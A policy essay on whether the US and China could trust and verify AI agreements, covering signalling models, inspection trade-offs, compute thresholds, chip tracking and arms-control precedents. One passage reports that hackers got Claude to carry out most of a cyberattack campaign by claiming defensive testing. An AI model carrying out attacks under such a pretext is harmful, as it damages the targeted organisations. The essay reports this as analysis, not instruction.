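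Public statements don't settle which game the governments think they are playing. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" sounds like a score of 5. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who says Beijing sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". But Amodei wrote this in an essay that called for slowing down, and his fear concerns the 0 in the table, the score for being the only one to hold back, which is compatible with either game.

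### Promises that cost something

A government can't see its rival's scores, so it must infer them from behaviour. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studied costly signals, which are actions that a state planning to exploit its rival would lose too much by imitating. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain a version in which states try a smaller deal before the main one.

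The size of the first, smaller deal matters. Suppose a trustworthy state has the scores in the table, while an exploiter has the top two reversed, with 4 for racing against a restrained rival and 3 for mutual restraint. Suppose also that each government thinks there is a 40% chance that the other is trustworthy. The first deal has a fraction α of the main deal's stakes, and a state that breaks it can expect its rival to race afterwards.

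- An exploiter that cheats immediately expects 2.8α from the first deal and 2 from the main one. If it behaves well at first and cheats later, it expects 1.2α and then 2.8. It cheats immediately if α is more than 1/2.
- A trustworthy state that keeps the first deal expects 1.6α and then 2.8. If it races immediately, it expects 2.4α and then 2. It keeps the first deal as long as α is no more than 1.

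If the stakes of the first deal are more than half those of the main deal, but no greater than them, only trustworthy states will keep it. In a smaller deal, an exploiter would behave well in order to cheat later. At 20% trust, the first deal works only if its stakes are about 22% to 29% of the main deal's, so very suspicious governments have to start smaller and have less room for error.

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies the idea to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks.

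Yoder and Haynes tested the theory in a laboratory. Trustworthy players recognised each other best when the first stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted, but they cooperated much less often than his model implies. Low initial trust also did lasting damage, whereas Kydd had argued that trustworthy states could find a suitable signal no matter how suspicious they were at first. Governments have more time and better information than laboratory subjects, but they have much more to lose.

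Official talks and exchanges of testing methods, like scientists' joint statements, don't prove much, because a country planning to exploit its rival's trust could easily take part in them. Letting the rival's experts watch tests of an unreleased frontier model would be better evidence, because such a country would have to give up some of the secrecy it needed.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

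Even a government that means what it promises may be unable to convince others, because it could later benefit from breaking the promise. This is called the commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could assure its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties, which it calls power shift and type shift.

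The promise has to hold after a power shift has made the United States much stronger. Its good behaviour now is weak evidence of how it would act then, because a state that hoped to dominate others would also behave well while it was still vulnerable. Making a large sacrifice to show good intentions helps less than it did for Gorbachev. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to make such a sacrifice, since doing so gives it time to gain the advantage. Concern for its reputation may not restrain the United States either, because other countries could do little to punish it once it was dominant, and American voters might not mind a broken promise to China.

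A deposit that the United States would forfeit by breaking its word might work better. If exploiting a restrained rival is worth 5 points and losing the deposit subtracts 1.5, exploitation is worth only 3.5. Holding back then makes sense for a government that is at least 80% confident that its rival will hold back too. But a deposit that looks enormous now could seem trivial once powerful AI had made the country many times richer.

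Type shift means that a country's leaders, or their aims, may change. The risk is obvious in the United States, which holds a presidential election every four years. Xi has led China since 2012, which reduces the risk of a sudden change of leader, but few people in Beijing could stop him if he changed his mind.

Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if rivals are unsure that AI could ever give one country so much power. Those rivals need only enough confidence in an American promise to make a preventive war look like the worse option.

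### What an inspector would learn

Inspections could ease a state's fear that its rival is secretly cheating on an agreement, but inspections intrusive enough to show compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this transparency-security trade-off makes it difficult for inspections to substitute for trust. For example, a visit to check that a military base has no banned missiles also helps the visitors plan an attack on the base.

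An agreement therefore has to make inspectors likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, while letting them learn little enough that their own government would rather keep the agreement than exploit what they found. Coe and Vaynman prove this with a long bargaining model, but a simpler example shows the idea.

Suppose a state gains 3 if it cheats without being caught and loses 2 if inspectors catch it. It will comply if the chance of being caught is at least 60%. The agreement is worth 4 to the inspecting government, but every 20 percentage points of detection reveals some of its own secrets, which it values at 1. It will keep the agreement if detection is at most 80%, so both sides will keep it at any level between 60% and 80%. If the same inspections reveal twice as much, the upper limit drops to 40% and no level satisfies both sides.

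In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states could always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however tempting cheating was. In practice, inspections have often revealed too much. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared exposing their weaknesses. But the great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections.

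Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Saddam told an American interrogator that he also didn't want Iran to see how weak Iraq was. Either motive would be a reason to obstruct inspectors even with no weapons to hide, so a Chinese or American refusal to open a data centre would be only weak evidence of cheating.

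The trade-off is unlikely to be equal for the two countries. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worse for a state that controls the press and keeps more of its affairs secret, since each inspection can reveal more. That description fits China, but the United States has more technical secrets to lose while its developers are ahead. A Chinese inspector who learned how a leading American model was trained could help China close the gap.

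### Why AI is unusually hard to limit

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares efforts to limit 24 military technologies. The comparison covers how easily outsiders could tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armies and the civilian economy used each technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used. The paper calls this combination a "dead zone". Cyber weapons and drones fall into it, and the only arms control agreement identified there was a flawed one on biological weapons.

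Promises about AI will probably be hard to verify. The chips that run a chatbot can also run software that selects targets, so an inspector might need access to the software itself. That access could reveal how to defeat a weapon or copy a commercial product.

The speed of AI development deepens these doubts. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that could cheat successfully in a short time needs closer monitoring. A developer might turn a commercial model into a much better hacking tool with a few weeks of extra training, without building anything a satellite could see. A limit on training compute would also become less useful as developers learned to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

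Katzke and Futerman agree that controls on AI in general would probably fail, but they are more hopeful about controls on superintelligence. They argue that no economy would depend on superintelligence before it was built, and that governments could keep the project to build it away from the computers that run military AI, so inspectors would see fewer secrets. This argument has some merit, but it assumes a separate project that outsiders could recognise, and the leading developers now train their most capable models as commercial products. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites.

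The military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger, so American intelligence could distinguish them. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Nothing similar has happened with AI yet. For technologies whose uses are hard to distinguish, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments focus on what states do with them instead of what they possess, although this means waiting until someone has done damage.

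### Washington's evidence

American officials most often cite Chinese hacking as a reason to doubt China's promises. In February 2024, American and allied agencies reported that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had broken into American energy, transport, water and communications networks and stayed in some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt those networks in a crisis. Chinese officials blamed a criminal gang. According to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese officials at a private meeting in December 2024 indirectly connected the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and the Americans took this as an admission. The intrusions are well documented, but the public has to rely largely on intelligence agencies to know who ordered them and why.

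In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and Claude carried out 80–90% of the work. Anthropic could see the requests, so its description of what Claude did is good evidence. It claimed "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state but published little that outsiders could use to check this. The link to the state needs separate proof because a skilled hacking group in China may not be working for the government, as with the undergraduates in Hunan whom Anthropic identified the following year.

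The charge of government involvement is weaker still in the dispute over distillation. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with "Chinese government awareness". Knowing about a campaign is different from ordering it. China called the accusation "groundless".

Washington also points out that Chinese companies can't easily refuse their government. Company law requires them to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and state bodies hold small stakes with special rights in units of ByteDance and Alibaba. These powers are publicly documented, but they don't prove that Beijing directed any particular act. Chinese analysts view American companies similarly. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension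 of American state power.

Hacking is better evidence of what a government will do to learn secrets than of whether it keeps its agreements. Washington and Moscow spied on each other throughout the Cold War while largely observing limits on missiles. A more relevant test came in September 2015, when Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye saw far fewer Chinese intrusions by the following year, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, and prosecutors charged two men they said had worked with Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied the accusations.

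### Beijing's evidence

China also has evidence of American hacking, some of it from leaked US documents. Files Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency (NSA) showed that the agency had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters. It was looking for links to the Chinese military and for ways to spy through equipment Huawei sold abroad. Later Chinese claims are harder to assess. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of cyberattacks on the centre that keeps China's official time, but the US government has not confirmed this.

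Chinese officials also complain that the United States imposes new restrictions while it is negotiating. The dates support them:

- On 14 May 2024, the day of the first official AI talks, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors.
- In September 2025, two weeks after trade talks in Madrid, Washington extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.
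- In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

On 3 September 2026, Xiao asked both governments to avoid new sanctions immediately before their AI talks. The American agencies made their accusation about distillation on 8 September, and Bessent met his Chinese counterpart on 20 September. The accusation was not a sanction, but it is unlikely to have helped build trust.

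The timing doesn't prove bad faith, because different American departments often work on different schedules and either government may want extra bargaining power before a meeting. China announced its rare-earth controls three weeks before Trump and Xi met in October 2025, and it proposed its controls on AI exports a month before the Shenzhen meeting. Xiao describes a deeper Chinese suspicion that the United States talks about security to hide an intention to contain China's development. The chip controls give this suspicion some support, but they don't show that Washington wants to hold back China's whole economy.

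Beijing's best-documented complaint is that American policy reverses between administrations. Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. He revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. His administration also reversed itself, stopping sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowing them again in July. Not every reversal hurts China, as the H20 and H200 sales show, but a Chinese negotiator can't be sure that the next president will keep the current one's promises.

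Americans mostly fear that China would secretly violate an agreement, a problem that inspections could help with. Chinese officials have more reason to fear that a future American president would openly cancel the agreement, which inspections couldn't prevent. A treaty approved by the Senate would be somewhat harder to abandon, but Trump withdrew from one such treaty, on intermediate-range missiles, in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

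### The Soviet bioweapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place within Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

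In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. The Soviet Union had broken its promise for well over a decade while other countries couldn't be sure.

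The American promise failed in a different way, because some Soviet officials did not believe it. President Richard Nixon had ended the US offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were still secretly making biological weapons. Soviet leaders may have given cheating a score of 5, or they may have trusted the United States too little to hold back. Inspections could have helped in either case, by making cheating riskier or by showing that the Americans were telling the truth.

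Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would put its biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. This was another example of the transparency-security trade-off, and American AI companies could make much the same objection to AI inspections.

In some ways, a secret AI programme would be harder to run than Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme. Biopreparat could grow anthrax in equipment that resembled a vaccine factory's, whereas the specialised chips for training a frontier model come from few suppliers. Foreigners can also test an AI model once its developer releases it, but they could not sample what Biopreparat was making. In other ways, cheating on AI would be easier, since a developer can copy a finished model in minutes and hide it on a few disks. The Soviet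 Union could not have built a bioweapons industry by accident, but an AI developer might break a limit on dangerous abilities without meaning to, because such abilities can appear during ordinary training. The rival government would then have to decide whether to believe it was a mistake.

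## How AI commitments could be verified

Nobody can check a promise to "develop AI responsibly", because people disagree about what would break it. A checkable promise has to specify something an outsider could measure, such as a rule that neither country will carry out a training run above $10^{26}$ operations without notifying the other. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* examines an agreement of this kind. Under such an agreement, both countries could keep developing AI, but they could no longer surprise each other with their largest projects. This would achieve less than a ban on dangerous models, but it would be easier to accept unless one side expects a short lead to become permanent.

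### From a pledge to a number of chips

Officials in both countries already use the figure of $10^{26}$, which appears in California's SB 53 and in China's draft export controls. It also converts easily into chips and days. An Nvidia H100 or H200 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations per second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice, or $4 \times 10^{14}$. A single chip would therefore need

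$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds}$$

which is about 2.9 million days. With 32,000 chips the run takes 90 days, and with 10,000 it takes about 289 days. To rule out a secret run, an inspector has to rule out 2.9 million chip-days of unexplained work, however the developer divides them up. The number of chips falls as they improve. Nvidia's next generation is a little more than twice as fast, so about 14,000 of those chips could finish in 90 days.

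The wording still leaves gaps. A developer might stop at $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, rename the model and continue training. SB 53 closes this gap by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. An agreement between governments would also have to say whether 8-bit and 16-bit operations count equally, since newer chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast. It would also have to specify whether a Chinese company's training run in a Malaysian data centre counts as China's.

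A rule may fail to cover the danger even if compliance is perfectly verified. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate problem that inspectors can't solve. For example, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 works out at about $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so OpenAI could have trained that model without notifying anyone under a rule with a higher notification threshold.

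### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Researchers from both countries and elsewhere wrote it, including Lu Chuanying of Tongji University and Wang Dong of Peking University, so it is harder to dismiss as an American scheme than most earlier work on the subject. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

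Oversight depends on people with access, such as an auditor who reads a developer's records or an inspector who visits a data centre. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing access to training. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* says that Chinese regulators can inspect a public service's training data and algorithms, but that no Chinese rule gives outside evaluators a permanent place in a laboratory. Both governments rely heavily on companies' self-reporting, and the UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) warns that this doesn't replace outside checks.

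Mathematical proofs can let one party check another's claims without seeing the private data behind them. As an article in Lawfare describes, the party holding the data runs an agreed program on it and shares the result, along with evidence that it used the right program and data. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried out this kind of arrangement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools.

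Anthropic published a more ambitious prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. A provider first publishes a mathematical fingerprint of its model's weights. After the model answers a request, the provider can produce a proof that the answer came from that model, and a customer can check the proof against the fingerprint. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that for Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, a proof for a typical request was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check.

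Producing a proof with FlashProve took about 72 times as much chip time as processing the request normally. That is too much for every request, but a provider that proved one randomly chosen answer in 10,000 would need less than 1% more computing power. A bigger obstacle is that FlashProve uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas commercial services use a faster, approximate kind. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's top choice at every step. A company would therefore have to change how it runs its models before it could use such strict proofs.

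Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help with "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). The proofs would suit a rule that companies may offer only models that have passed certain tests, but not the rule about $10^{26}$ operations, because a proof of which model answered doesn't show how much computing power was used to train it.

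Infrastructure-based methods build the checks into chips, networks and buildings. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes software from the company Lucid Computing that runs in a protected area of an AI chip. The software gives outsiders a yes-or-no answer to a narrow question, such as whether somebody is using the chip for training.

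### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues divide an inspector's job in two. He has to confirm that declared work is what the developer claims, and that there is no undeclared work anywhere else. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle do both:

| Layer | What it observes | Who must be trusted | How ready it is | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
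| Security features in the chips | Records of the code, models and data that each chip used | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Some features are common, but hard problems remain | A hidden flaw lets the owner falsify the records |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The makers of the taps and the engineers who vet them | Needs new hardware and methods | The developer disguises one task as another |
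| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals, compared with the declared work | The makers of the sensors and the people who run the comparison | Needs new sensors and secure computers | Fake records pass the comparison, or somebody tampers with a sensor |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Employees and whoever receives their reports | Could start soon | The few people who know are loyal or afraid |
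| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | The interviewers | Could start soon | Employees lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Information from agents, hacking and intercepted messages | Each government's own agencies | Already in use | Spies miss the project or can't reveal their evidence |

The sensor layer relies on inspectors being able to repeat parts of a training run. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model. An inspector can pick two consecutive copies, repeat the work between them and check whether the result matches. A 90-day run contains 2,160 one-hour segments. If the developer has faked a tenth of them, repeating 22 randomly chosen segments exposes the fraud about 90% of the time. If the run used 32,000 chips, an inspector with 1,000 similar chips would need about a month to repeat those 22 hours. The repetition shows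 that the declared work is real, and the power readings help show that the chips weren't also doing something else.

Companies are already developing tools to verify AI commitments. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that these tools would let the two countries control the pace of AI development without relying on naive trust. Amodo sells this kind of technology, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion.

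Independent researchers are more cautious about how soon verification will work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the three technical layers until hardware and software improve substantially. Their report is a working paper that hadn't been formally peer reviewed. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments couldn't verify rules for computing in data centres today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They think rules for AI in weapons would remain very hard to verify even then, which is a problem for the understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

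Scher and Thiergart (2024) seem more hopeful about the near term in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They argue that many agreements could be verified even if governments needed them very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. But how much access inspectors need depends on what the agreement allows. In his review *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, points out that pausing training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. An inspector can easily confirm that a building is using no electricity, but confirming that 32,000 busy chips are all answering customers' questions is much harder. Without the unfinished tools, inspectors would have to see almost everything to do it.

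### Checking a sample

Suppose a country declares a million AI chips and misuses 1% of them, or 10,000. An inspector picks 300 chips at random and checks what each is doing. His chance of finding at least one misused chip is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

A sample of 300 would be just as likely to detect misuse if the country had ten million chips and misused 1% of them. But that 1% would be 100,000 chips, enough to reach $10^{26}$ operations in a month. The inspector would need to check about 3,000 chips to have the same chance of detecting the misuse of only 10,000.

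Repeated checks make the run much easier to detect. Since 10,000 chips need 289 days to finish it, an inspector who takes a fresh sample of 300 chips each month has about nine chances to catch it. If every sampled chip passed for a year, the inspector could be 95% confident that the average share of chips being misused was below 0.09%. Up to about 300,000 chip-days of work could still go unexplained over that year, a tenth of what the run requires.

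These figures assume that the developer can't predict the sample and move its work to other chips in time, and that a check always detects misuse. If checks detect it only half the time, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of revealing the cheating. False alarms are probably the more serious problem, because identical AI calculations can give slightly different results on different chips. If honest work fails the check 1% of the time, a sample of 300 will produce about three alarms when nobody is cheating. The two governments would argue about every alarm unless they had already agreed how to investigate them.

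### Chips that nobody declared

These checks cover only the chips on the list. If the United States declared a million chips and hid another 32,000 on a military base, Chinese inspectors could examine every declared chip and still miss a run above the limit.

Nuclear inspections that cover only declared material can miss secret work, as happened in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing wrong, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly in other buildings on the same site. The agency later adopted an additional agreement that gives its inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples in countries that accept it.

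Satellite photographs can reveal a large building with cooling equipment and its own electrical substation. Baker and colleagues treat them as a useful supplement rather than a full layer of verification, because a state can put chips underground or inside an ordinary factory. Electricity use is a better clue. A cluster of 32,000 H100 chips, with its servers and cooling, would use roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes. A power company would notice, but a foreign government might not if the chips shared a site with an aluminium smelter, which can use several hundred megawatts.

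Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Few factories can make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips leaving them and then confirm where the chips go. The count would have to be very accurate. If a country has bought a million chips and inspectors find 970,000, the missing 30,000 could complete the training run in just over three months. Inspectors would also need to watch data centres destroy their broken chips, to make sure no working chips left as scrap.

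Whistleblowers can reveal what these records do not show. If 100 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is 63%. If each has only a 0.1% chance, it is about 10%. The Soviet bioweapons programme stayed secret for a long time, which suggests that a closed state can keep each person's chance of reporting very low.

If satellites have a 40% chance of finding a hidden site, supply records 50% and whistleblowers 30%, multiplying their chances of failure gives a 21% chance that all three miss it, assuming the failures are unrelated. The real chance is likely to be higher, because a government that is good at frightening its employees is probably also good at hiding buildings and falsifying records.

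### What nuclear arms control offers

The most useful nuclear precedents involved physical differences that both sides could measure. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had the same first stage. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) describes. Americans also lived near the gates of the missile factory at Votkinsk from 1988 to 2009 and could X-ray containers large enough to hold a banned missile. They did not have to enter the workshops, where they could have learned how the Soviets built missiles.

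Help Net Security argues that AI offers no signal comparable to a missile's, because a model's weights do not show an outside observer whether it will escalate a conflict. That is true of a model's behaviour, but an agreement about chips would be closer to the missile treaty, since inspectors could count chips at factories and data centres. They would still learn less than the missile inspectors did, because an SS-20 was known to be dangerous and a chip can be used for almost anything.

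Governments could also promise not to obstruct each other's satellite monitoring. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the SALT I agreement on missiles, both signed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites and other "national technical means" that each used to monitor the other, and not to hide relevant facilities deliberately. Under a later treaty, the United States cut up old bombers and left the pieces in the Arizona desert long enough for Russian satellites to photograph them. For AI, each government could promise not to build large data centres underground, disguise their cooling systems or jam the satellites that photograph them. Both governments would give up little, since each country already photographs the other's territory, and any attempt at concealment would then be suspicious in itself.

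The nuclear test ban talks show that engineers can't settle every question about verification. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over inspections. In early 1963, Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither number was a technical result, as War on the Rocks points out. Each reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

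The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a limit much like a threshold on training compute. But Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately, and the treaty didn't take effect until 1990. The Joint Verification Experiment helped, and Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a precedent for cooperation on AI. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site and compared their methods. American and Chinese engineers could similarly try to estimate the size of a harmless training run in each other's data centres. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using the two governments' AI dialogue to prepare verification measures.

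War on the Rocks argues that improving one part of AI verification may make another part worse. If inspectors used AI to analyse power readings, they might find violations more reliably but also learn when a company was about to finish its next model. The company would then want less detailed readings, which would make cheating easier and give domestic opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more inspections. This is the transparency-security trade-off again, with the added difficulty that nobody can predict how much a clever analyst will learn from a given set of readings.

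### Location checks and the dispute over the H20

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers after $t$ milliseconds is at most $100t$ kilometres away. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it can't be in mainland China, because a signal to Guangzhou and back takes at least 26. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but not closer. The main weakness, according to Scher and Thiergart, is that a smuggler could extract the secret key a chip uses to sign its answers and put that key in a cheap device near the server.

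Some American politicians wanted location checks on AI chips to prevent smuggling. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Representative Bill Foster said he was preparing a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

On 31 July 2025, two weeks after the US government let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited the politicians' demands and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and that building them in would help hackers.

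The regulator released no technical evidence, and outsiders can't easily confirm Nvidia's denial because its chips contain tens of billions of transistors. China's suspicion has some basis, since leaked documents showed that the US National Security Agency had intercepted network equipment on its way to customers and added spying devices. But the accusation was also convenient for a government that wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Free Times reports that China cites the episode as a reason to distrust Western verification technology.

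Part of the problem was that American proposals combined checking with punishment. A chip can report its location without also letting a foreign government shut it down. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any mechanism that does both, and suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement. A Chinese buyer might tolerate a chip that both governments could locate, but would be foolish to build a business on one that Washington could switch off during a trade dispute.

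### Hardware that both governments could trust

The dispute would arise in reverse if China offered to verify its promises with Huawei chips. Each government therefore needs equipment that it can examine for itself. This equipment could be far simpler than an AI chip because it would only have to record or compare data.

Engineers from both countries might have a factory make a large batch of devices from a published design. Each side would then pick some at random, cut them open and compare them with the design under a microscope. They would install others from the same batch in sealed cases that would reveal tampering. If the manufacturer had sabotaged 5% of the batch, a random sample of 20 would have about a 64% chance of including a sabotaged device. The examiners would still have to recognise the sabotage, and Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design among the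 problems that still need research.

Harack and colleagues propose combining simple verification devices in ordinary data centres with a special data centre that both governments have examined. Inspectors could repeat samples of a developer's work in the special centre without taking away the developer's models or data. The centre would still need fast AI chips, which would probably come from one of the two rivals. Its designers could limit the danger of a backdoor by physically isolating the chips so that they had no way to send data out. Another proposal avoids shared electronics as far as possible. Each government uses its own computer, and a piece of glass splits the light signals entering and leaving a data centre so that both computers receive them.

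Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one tamper-resistant device for existing chips in less than two years, but they did not predict that anyone would start the work. David found in December 2026 that the technical tools still weren't ready.

### Equal rules, unequal information

Even if both countries accepted the same checks, China would learn more than the United States. American data centres leave far more public evidence than Chinese ones, through planning hearings, court cases, company accounts and complaints about electricity bills. Chinese employees also take a greater risk if they reveal a danger. The United States might therefore demand more inspections in China than it allowed at home, to make up for what Beijing could learn from American newspapers, but Chinese negotiators would see this as discrimination.

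China may have other reasons to hesitate over verified limits on AI. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel draws on his experience as an American diplomat and compares AI with nuclear weapons, where China seems to prefer to catch up rather than negotiate limits from a weaker position. He thinks Beijing may also see proposals for verified limits as a hidden attempt to contain it.

Other Chinese experts want verification to come first. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that rivals shouldn't wait to rebuild trust before cooperating, and should instead jointly develop tests whose results don't depend on goodwill. This differs from the traditional approach that Xiao, a colleague at Tsinghua, attributes to Chinese diplomats. Dong also explains why existing tests persuade neither side. Beijing sees a testing system based on closed American models as inseparable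 from the interests of the companies that make them, while a pledge that nobody outside China can check does little to reassure Washington.

Chip supplies create another imbalance. Most of the world's advanced AI chips are designed by American companies and made in Taiwan, so American officials can estimate how many China has imported, apart from smuggled ones. They know much less about the chips that Huawei designs and mainland factories make. As China's own production grows, supply records will cover a shrinking share of its chips. Unless China let inspectors into its factories, American officials would have to rely more on satellites and spies.

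Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls make verification easier by keeping AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. But the controls also make it harder by encouraging Chinese companies to buy domestic chips that foreigners can't count. Beijing's limits on H200 imports have the same effect.

An agreement would also need to define what counts as an AI chip. Chinese companies have ordered 3 million of Nvidia's weaker graphics cards, which are hard to classify. If each did a twentieth of an H200's useful work, together they would match 150,000 H200s. Their slower connections make them poor at training large models, but it would be risky for inspectors to ignore them, because that could change.

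### Ways around a compute limit

Better algorithms may be the most serious threat to an agreement based on computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years from now could match today's $10^{26}$-operation model with an eighth of the operations, or about 4,000 chips running for 90 days. Two years after that, the developer would need only about 500 chips to do it in the same time.

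Governments could respond by lowering the limit on a fixed schedule, but each reduction would bring more companies and universities under inspection. Harack and colleagues assume rapid algorithmic progress and design their proposals to work in small data centres too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. This would keep the limit effective for longer, but inspectors would find forbidden research much harder to detect than a forbidden data centre. Better algorithms would be less of a problem for a modest agreement meant to give warning of the largest projects, which would remain useful as long as the most capable models still need the most computing power.

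Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. The November 2026 American rule allows a foreign data centre to offer Chinese customers about 750 H100s without a licence, so 43 such centres would together have about 32,000 chips. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips instead of buildings.

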